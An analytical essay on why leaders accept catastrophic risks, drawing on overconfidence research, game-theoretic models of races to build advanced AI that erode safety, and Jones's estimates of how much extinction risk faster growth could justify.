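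Evidence from professional forecasts is more mixed. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman's survey measured quick intuitions, whereas these analysts were doing their jobs. Careful procedures may therefore correct much of the bias, at least among people whose work is forecasting, though leaders can still ignore their forecasts.

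### From confidence to aggression

Overconfidence matters here only if it changes what people do. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a war game for 200 players, described in *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009). Each player ran an imaginary country for six rounds, dividing its wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. In each round, players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They expected a bonus if they won. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank against the others.

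Players who attacked without provocation had predicted, on average, that they would finish 60th, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. The true average has to be about 100th, so both groups overestimated themselves by more than the 15 places that separated them. Players who expected to do best tended to finish worst. The link between overconfidence and unprovoked attack was statistically significant only among men. The researchers measured confidence without trying to change it, so some players may have expected a high rank because they already planned to attack. Still, this is more direct evidence than the market forecasts, because it connects what people believed with a choice that harmed others.

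Kahneman, a psychologist, and Renshon, a political scientist, made a broader claim in *Foreign Policy* in 2007. They argued that almost all the biases psychologists had recently discovered favour hawks, meaning people who are suspicious and aggressive in a conflict. Some of these biases, which they call positive illusions, are exaggerated beliefs about one's own abilities, control and prospects. In one study they cite, people starting small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though about a third of such businesses succeed. Other biases concern the enemy. People blame an opponent's hostile acts on his character, overlook the pressures he is under, and assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to him. According to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the leaders of every country about to fight in the First World War saw themselves as less hostile than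 their adversaries.

Another bias is that, when a decision has two stages, people tend to focus on the second and forget that they may never reach it. Kahneman and Renshon apply this to Israel's debate in the 1970s about returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. Suppose that keeping the territory meant a 50% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing if war came. Returning it would double the chance of losing a war to 20%, but cut the chance of war to 10%. The overall chance of a lost war would fall from 5% to 2%, yet someone who thinks only about what happens once war begins will want to keep the territory. A leader can make the same mistake about a new weapon by asking how useful it would be in a war and forgetting that building it may make war more likely.

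Two of the seven biases on their list, a special dislike of losses and a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss, concern how much people mind an outcome rather than how likely they think it is, so they fit better with explanations based on risk attitude. The biases about enemies matter less for a civilian technology such as a power station, where there may be no enemy to misjudge.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a letter to *Foreign Policy* reprinted in *Disagreement Case Study*, objected that inaccurate beliefs don't always lead to bad outcomes. The best salespeople, for instance, really believe in their product, however good or bad it is. *American Heritage* objected to one of the article's examples, the prediction that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk", because the first phase of the war went more easily than many had expected. But that phase ended with the fall of Baghdad. In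 Friedman's account of the decision to invade, the main misjudgement was the belief that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments behind their list did not involve conflict, and they offer each bias as a hypothesis for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time. They also accept that optimism can lead people to expect too much from negotiations. A count of biases also does not measure their strength. A single strong bias towards leaving things as they are could outweigh several weak ones that favour action.

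### A model in which overconfidence pays

Hanson's objection has a mathematical counterpart. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2011, modelled two individuals who can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one takes the prize. On average, an individual therefore gets

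p(win)(r − c) − p(lose)c + p(unopposed)r,

where the three probabilities are those of winning a fight, losing one, and claiming the prize unopposed.

Each individual claims the prize if it believes it is stronger than its rival. It estimates the rival's strength with a random error, and its estimate of its own strength is off by a fixed amount k, which is positive for overconfident individuals and zero for accurate ones. Types of individual that do well become more common, either because they have more offspring or because others copy them.

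Overconfident individuals have two advantages in this contest: they never give up a prize they would have won, and they sometimes collect prizes that a stronger but more cautious rival has left unclaimed. For example, if the prize adds 3 to an individual's payoff and a fight subtracts 1, even someone who is sure to lose any fight gains on average by claiming the prize, as long as the rival stays out more than a quarter of the time.

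In the simplest version of the model, where errors in judging a rival are all the same size, overconfidence takes over the whole population when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting. If the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold is 0.7 times. Underconfidence takes over below the threshold, and accurate self-assessment wins only exactly at it. The bias also grows with uncertainty about rivals, so Johnson and Fowler predicted especially strong overconfidence about new and complex technologies. Nobody in the model bluffs, because rivals can't see each other's confidence, so Moore and Bazerman are wrong to describe it as a model where a weak contestant scares off a stronger one by displaying confidence.

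The model assumes that a fight harms only those who fight. Suppose that each fight also does 100 units of harm, spread evenly over a population of 100 people. Everyone loses 1 unit, including bystanders, so the overconfident do as well relative to everyone else as before. Overconfidence therefore spreads just as fast, even though each fight now leaves the population 99 units worse off overall. When the risk is shared, the success of overconfident people no longer shows that their overconfidence does any good. If the harm is a catastrophe that permanently ends the contest, no later gains from boldness can make up for it.

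In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals misjudge their strength relative to a rival, which is different from misjudging the danger of a technology. A leader may wrongly believe that her country will win a technology race while knowing exactly how likely an accident is. The individuals in the model also have no taste for risk, yet they behave as if they were weighing a gamble.

Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have inherited overconfidence from a time when prizes were large relative to the harm from fighting, and that it does harm now that wars are so destructive. In the war game, the most confident players tended to do worst, which fits this warning better than the idea that overconfidence is an advantage.

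### Personalist leaders and new weapons

McDermott's main argument is that these problems are worst under personalist leaders, whose power rests on themselves more than on institutions. Many of the newer nuclear states, and others seeking the bomb, have such leaders. They don't need to persuade a parliament or a coalition, so they can act on instinct, and they trust their instincts more because those instincts won them power. They also promote loyal people over competent ones, so they may have nobody around them who understands the limits of artificial intelligence or hypersonic missiles. McDermott expects these factors to reinforce one another, making nuclear deterrence more likely to fail than any of them would alone.

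Evidence supports the individual parts of this argument. Experiments have found overconfidence in many kinds of people, and the war game, which McDermott helped to run, linked overconfidence to attacks. Her examples show that leaders make such errors. She notes that President Putin expected the invasion of Ukraine to take three days, but the war was entering its fourth year as she wrote.

McDermott infers that personalist leaders are more overconfident than others, but she has no measurements of their confidence to compare with anyone else's. Some of her examples, such as Carter's avoidance of Vance, even come from a democracy. Another is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose promoters insisted that its engine and clutch problems could be overcome, and whose crashes killed more than sixty people. Most of Friedman's overconfident officials also worked for NATO governments.

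Making decisions in a group may not improve judgement either. Friedman cites three large experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues on biases like those on Kahneman and Renshon's list. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. If institutions do make democracies safer, they may do so through vetoes rather than better judgement.

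### Remedies

The best-measured remedy is a two-minute explanation. Before the survey, Friedman told some of the officials in writing that earlier participants had been far too sure of themselves, and showed them a graph of the results. He scored accuracy by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. Officials who read the explanation averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. Answering "50%" to everything would score 0.250, so the explanation closed about two-fifths of the gap between the officials' score and that baseline. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

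Longer training also helps. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, volunteers who took a one-hour online course made significantly better predictions about world events than those who did not. Kelly and Mandel found that six instructional videos improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. These results are more encouraging than those for the finance executives, who had years of feedback but no training in how to use it.

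It is harder to say how much such training would help with rare disasters. Friedman advises officials to treat anything they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be sensible for statements like those in the survey, but a leader who applied it to every one-in-a-million risk would reject almost every project. Officials who learn to be less sure about world politics still won't know whether the chance of a reactor accident is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

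McDermott recommends that leaders ask themselves why they might be wrong, because people find it easier to think of reasons why they are right. She gives no figures for how much this helps, and doubts that some leaders could do it. A devil's advocate can raise the objections instead, but a leader can hold the meeting without that person, as happened to Vance. She also proposes that leaders work through a checklist before authorising the use of nuclear weapons, and credits checklists with saving over 100,000 lives a year in hospitals. But the hospital lists included steps that staff already knew they should take, such as washing their hands, whereas a leader who has misjudged an unfamiliar danger has no known right answer to be reminded of.

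Another approach is to forecast from similar past cases. People regularly underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy, because they think about their plans and forget how long similar tasks took them before. Experiments suggest that they don't make this mistake about other people's projects. An entrepreneur who started from the one-in-three success rate of small businesses would begin far closer to the truth than one who assumed 80%, and the finance executives could have found a realistic range by looking up past returns. Breaking a task into its parts also reduces the planning fallacy, because it reveals overlooked steps.

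For a new technology, though, there may be too few past cases to estimate the risk. It takes 29 independent cases, all without a disaster, to be 95% confident that the risk is below 10%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Developers have to use cases from older technologies, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which cases are similar enough to count.

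## The view that competition creates the danger whoever is in charge

Suppose a head of government is neither unusually bold nor overconfident. She correctly puts the chance that a new technology will cause a worldwide catastrophe at 20%. She counts catastrophe as nine times as bad as success is good, which gives her an acceptance threshold of 10%. If nobody else could build the technology, she wouldn't build it either, because building is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. But suppose a rival state will certainly build it if she doesn't, at the same 20% risk, and the rival's success would bring her nothing. Standing aside is then worth −1.8, because a catastrophe would reach her country anyway. Building is still worth −1, so she builds, even though she would prefer that nobody did.

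A more cautious successor would do the same. If he counted catastrophe as 99 times as bad as success is good, building would be worth −19 to him and standing aside −19.8. Better estimates wouldn't stop him, because his estimate is already right. People who blame competition for the danger think that leaders of hazardous projects are often in this position, and that only a change in what they expect from their rivals will make them stop. The argument applies only when the risk is shared, because if an accident would harm only the country that caused it, either leader could stand aside and let the rival take the chance.

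Support for this view comes mainly from formal models of what rational players would do under stated assumptions. Such models can show that a race is enough to make level-headed people take terrible risks, but not that real leaders are in such a race.

### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability at building AI is a number c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

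Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leading team chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leading team win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

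s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leading team wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 for conceding. With a lead of 0.5, the leading team could be completely safe.

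Enmity here measures how much is at stake in winning. For a leader who gets nothing from a rival's success, it equals B/(B + L), which is also her acceptance threshold. The head of government in the opening example has an enmity of 0.1. If her team led by only 0.05, she would choose a safety level of 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster, five times what she would accept without a rival. With a lead of 0.1 or more, she would take no risk at all. If two teams' capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% when enmity is 1 and about 5% when it is 0.1. So a race can push a cautious leader far beyond her own threshold, but the danger still depends on who is in charge.

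### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
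| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its own strength has an even chance of beating a single rival. Cutting safety would improve that chance a little but make disaster more likely if the team won. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely win with full precautions. When two teams learn that they are almost level, the slightest cut could decide the race. Close races are also more common than races between two weak teams. With capabilities between 0 and 2, there is a 19% chance that two teams are within 0.2 of each other, but only a 1% chance that both are below 0.2.

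These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part in a race between two states. If a state's performance is k, its capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating a rival with performance k′ is

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

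When luck matters, it can be safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when luck mattered more (m below 6) and more dangerous when it mattered less (m above 6). States compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Learning that they are evenly matched tempts them to cut corners on safety, but the temptation fades quickly as luck becomes more important, because a small cut no longer decides the race. If capabilities are secret, a weak state can't tell whether it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks. States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than those that do.

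Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They suggest that the atomic bomb race became more decisive as this uncertainty fell. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. But it had also entered the war by then, so a rise in enmity would explain the change just as well.

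A race can become less dangerous as it gets closer. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait while they learn how to use a technology safely. A state that is behind will wait if its rival is only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. If hostility is high and the gap is small enough, it deploys early and hopes to win, so the risk may fall once it has caught up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety research can also increase the risk, because making a dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have held back.

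### More competitors, less safety

In business, too, competition may leave fewer resources for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

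Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose two firms would spend enough on safety to keep the chance of catastrophe at 5%, while ten would let it rise to 20%. With the head of government's stakes, reaching AGI first is worth 0.5 when there are two firms and −1 when there are ten. The ten still race because losing is worth even less, at −1.8. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

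The critical number also matters for policies that restrict resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms that expect to benefit from AGI will spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with two or three firms.

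In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the danger comes from competition itself. In the main example, three laboratories go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and have a 6% chance of causing one.

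The laboratories race because each wants to win the commercial prize and each ignores most of the harm that its speed does to the others. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If instead each laboratory took full account of the risk it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

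The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into making AI more capable, then calculated how strong competition would have to be to explain that share. The calculation is not evidence that competition is really that strong.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Common sense suggests that if the disaster were terrible enough, everyone would stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference. Two developers can each deploy an AI system worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise does harm D to both of them. Deploying costs I, and the developer who comes second gets a share S of the value. The one who deploys first can expect

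(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), but it is worth more than zero only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where developers deploy even though they expect a loss.

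Suppose that π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200, and that the second developer gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the system is worth 40, the expected value of deploying first is −18, while that of coming second is −40. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the region would still begin at 12.5 but extend to 512.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

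The effect is even stronger when each developer believes that its own system would be safer. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first seems to prevent an expected harm of 0.1 × 200 = 20. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the developer would deploy even if the system were worth nothing. A larger D now gives it more reason to deploy first. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by serving as a warning. But if each of two developers thinks the other is less safe, at least one of them is wrong, and both competition and overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others, are driving the race.

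Tan's conclusion depends on the strong assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy at once and be just as likely to cause a disaster. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer as developers spend longer on safety research, so if waiting made the rival wait too, both would face less risk. Tan describes a 2025 study for RAND, a research organisation, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled two players deciding whether to start racing. They found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from losing control of AI was greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this result applies only before a race begins.

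In other models, though, the prospect of a worse disaster can restrain players who are already competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose its level of safety, and found that races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the potential disaster gets worse. They also found that if autocracies mind disasters less, a democracy would take fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. Competition makes the more careful state less careful in that case, but the danger still starts with a leader who accepts more risk.

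Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, went further by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race forever or keep pace with safety research. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because the firm in front would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

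Slowing down is worthwhile in this model because the danger depends on how far the leading firm has progressed. In Tan's model, a developer who waits doesn't reduce the danger at all. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a cautious leader can gain time or would leave the same dangerous decision to someone else.

### The objection that racing provokes racing

The head of government in the opening example was certain that her rival would build. If she puts the chance at only q, her acceptance threshold becomes

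B/(B + (1 − q)L).

With B = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10% if the rival will never build, 18% if the rival is 50% likely to build, and 53% if the rival is 90% likely to build. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, she should build only if q is above 56%. If q is actually 40% but she believes it is 70%, she will build by mistake because she has misjudged her rival, even if she has judged the technology correctly.

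*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing make this kind of mistake and also overestimate the prize. The usual case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and loss of control over AI. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back.

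They cut the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate its rivals. A small lead might not be enough. Foreign spies could steal the winner's AI, or a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Rapid progress might produce a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller prize means less enmity. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the leading team in the earlier example could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

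They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing the rival that it must not fall behind. Writing in 2025, they didn't think a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. A country that raced because it thought a race was inevitable might therefore start one.

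The missile race of the 1950s is a partial example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for the rush, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by sharing its true capabilities. But fear of a stronger rival can't explain why the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, when it had known for years that it was ahead.

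The objection is weaker if the rival is committed to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race, and even in their revised payoffs, racing is better than holding back in that case (1 against 0). Their payoffs are also meant only to rank the outcomes. If racing alone were even slightly better than mutual restraint, each country would again do better by racing whatever the other did. Better information could also lead a trusting leader to race, if it showed that her rival was closer to success than she thought.

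Even so, the objection shows that leaders' beliefs still matter in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Whether competition or misjudgement would be to blame depends on whether the rival was actually racing and how bad second place would be.

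### Commitments to go slower

If leaders are trapped in a race, they should welcome a rule that slows everyone down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI in September 2026, and that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. These statements fit the view that competition creates the danger, but they also fit some critics' suspicion that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from competitors.

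A single firm might be able to slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. According to UChicago Harris, they also find that a cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms.

In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one laboratory slows down slightly depends on the number of laboratories and the size of the prize. Each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. But if several rivals remain, another month's lead may also improve a laboratory's odds by more than before, which encourages speed. If there are only two laboratories, the other one slows down. If there are three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times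 what each laboratory would have without winning it, and if there are four, more than eight times. Even when the rivals slow down, one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all of them.

A promise to follow a common rule isn't credible on its own, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh show how the threat of a renewed race can sustain an agreement. Both firms keep pace with safety research as long as each sees the other doing so, and race forever if either breaks the agreement. This works only if the firms discover cheating quickly. If they can hide their newest systems for long enough, a cheat can build a lead worth more than continued cooperation, unless the danger is so high that even a cheat would lose by racing. Information therefore helps here, although it increased the danger in Armstrong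 and colleagues' model, where teams chose only once and couldn't respond to each other.

Another approach is to reduce the advantage of winning. In Tan's example, with D = 200, the suicide region disappears if the second developer receives about 44% of the system's value. The developers would also wait until deploying was worthwhile for both together. But they would have to agree to the split before either knew who would win, and the loser would have to trust the winner to pay. Tan also proposes making developers deposit money they lose if they deploy without independent safety certification. To have the same effect, the penalty would have to be twice the harm a catastrophe would do to each developer, which Tan accepts is impossible if the harm is global ruin.

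Gan finds that immediately publishing every advance in AI capabilities would also remove the incentive to race, because no laboratory could get ahead. In practice, laboratories would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

The main agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development or set penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed it in late September 2026. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though audits could still reduce the risk if they led to more safety work. In the main example, making every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The laboratories respond by raising the share they devote to making AI more capable from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing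 for their customers.

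## The view that bold risk-taking is justified

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the public's acceptance threshold is 10%. A leader who then refuses a project with a 5% risk leaves the public worse off. Defenders of bold leaders think many hazardous projects are like this. They argue that leaders often go ahead because an honest estimate of the danger falls below any sensible acceptance threshold, and that excessive caution does harm that is harder to see, such as leaving diseases uncured.

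Boldness can even correct the excessive caution of developers who would capture little of a project's gain but bear the whole loss. If such a developer accepts a risk of at most 1%, she will turn down a project with a 5% risk when she judges the risk correctly. If she is overconfident and puts the risk at 0.5%, she will build it, and on average other people will benefit from her mistake.

### Overconfident executives and innovation

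The best evidence that bold leaders benefit others comes from business. Economists infer how confident former chief executives were from what they did with their stock options. Much of a chief executive's wealth already depends on one company, so a cautious executive will usually cash in profitable options when the rules allow it and invest the money elsewhere. The economists Malmendier and Tate counted executives as overconfident if they kept options that were already highly profitable, presumably because those executives expected the share price to keep rising.

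Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied this measure to large public companies from 1980 to 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it. The link held when Galasso and Simcoe compared each company with itself over time, and it was stronger in more competitive industries. According to *Overconfidence leads to innovation* (2010), a summary of an early version of the study, the weighted count rose by 25% to 35% when an overconfident chief executive took over.

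Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found much the same for 1993 to 2003, using press coverage as well as stock options to identify overconfident executives. Companies run by these executives invested more in innovation and got more innovation from each dollar of research spending. Their share prices swung more widely, but their sales, profitability and market value were no lower than at other companies. The extra innovation appeared only in industries that were already innovative.

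It is less clear that these studies measured overconfidence. An executive may also keep her stock options because she minds the risk less, which is how Brenner interpreted the same decision. Unusual talent is a less likely explanation. In *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina compared the options measure with detailed assessments of executives and found that those the measure labels overconfident tended to have lower general ability.

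The studies also can't show that boldness is good when a technology is hazardous, because patents and profits don't measure harm to outsiders. An investor who puts 1 into each of ten bold companies makes money if nine fail and the tenth returns 20, because the investor can't lose more than 1 on any company. If one failure in a hundred also did 10,000 units of harm to other people, the nine failures would do 900 units of harm on average, none of which would appear in the investor's accounts. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* likewise accepts that overconfidence can help a company make valuable but risky investments, but warns that it leads people to misjudge value and risk.

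### Trading growth against extinction

The case for boldly pursuing a technology that could kill everyone has to rest on the size of the gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking in exchange for much faster economic growth. Jones starts from the value Americans place on staying alive, typically estimated at $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

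A simple example shows how the reasoning works. Let death be worth 0 and life at today's income be worth 6, and suppose that success would multiply everyone's income by ten. How much better life would become depends on relative risk aversion, γ. If c is income as a multiple of today's, Jones's formula for the value of life is

u(c) = 6 + ln c, when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), and

u(c) = ū − 1/((γ − 1)c^(γ−1)), when γ is greater than 1.

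The constant ū makes life at today's income worth 6, so it is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − p)u(10) is more than 6, which makes the acceptance threshold

p* = 1 − 6/u(10).

With logarithmic utility, a tenfold increase in income raises the value of life from 6 to 8.30, and the threshold is 28%. When γ is 2, the value rises only to 6.9 and the threshold is 13%. When γ is 3, the value rises to 6.495 and the threshold is 8%.

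| Relative risk aversion | Tenfold income | Unlimited income | Tenfold income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 46% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 31% |

When γ is 2, no income can make life worth more than 7, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most one in seven. With logarithmic utility, the value of life has no upper limit, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

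Longer lives raise the thresholds much more than extra money does, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional purchases do. The last column of the table uses Jones's assumptions that people discount the future by 1% a year and that 1% of them die each year. Together, these reduce the weight of each successive year by 2%. If AI halved the death rate, the weight would fall by only 1.5% a year, which would make the whole future worth a third more.

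Jones assumes that AI would raise annual economic growth from 2% to 10% instead of making everyone rich at once, so his own thresholds for income alone are lower when γ is 2 or 3, at 4.9% and 1.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, they rise to 29% and 26.5%. Giving the distant future more weight can raise or lower the threshold. When γ is 2, it lowers the threshold from 7% to 3% if AI brings unlimited wealth but no health benefits, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

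Small disagreements about the danger can matter just as much. In another version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, people should use it for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start using it at all. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

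In Jones's framework, the decision can also depend on the leader's attitude to risk. Brenner's estimates of executives' relative risk aversion (γ) had a median of about one and a mean of about three. Two executives with those values would accept risks of up to 28% and 8%, respectively, for the same tenfold gain. But wealth should make leaders more cautious. When γ is 2, a person on half the average income would accept a 26% risk of death to become ten times richer, while someone on ten times the average would accept only 1.3%. A very rich leader who goes ahead at a higher risk must want something other than personal consumption, or must believe that the risk is lower.

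### A good gamble, badly taken

Even a project that clears the threshold may carry far more risk than necessary. Suppose γ is 2 and a project offers a tenfold income at a 5% risk of extinction. It is worth 0.95 × 6.9 = 6.56, compared with 6 for doing nothing. Giving up a tenth of the new income would barely reduce the welfare of people that rich, so if doing so cut the risk to 2%, the project's value would rise to 6.75.

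Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much to spend on this kind of precaution. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

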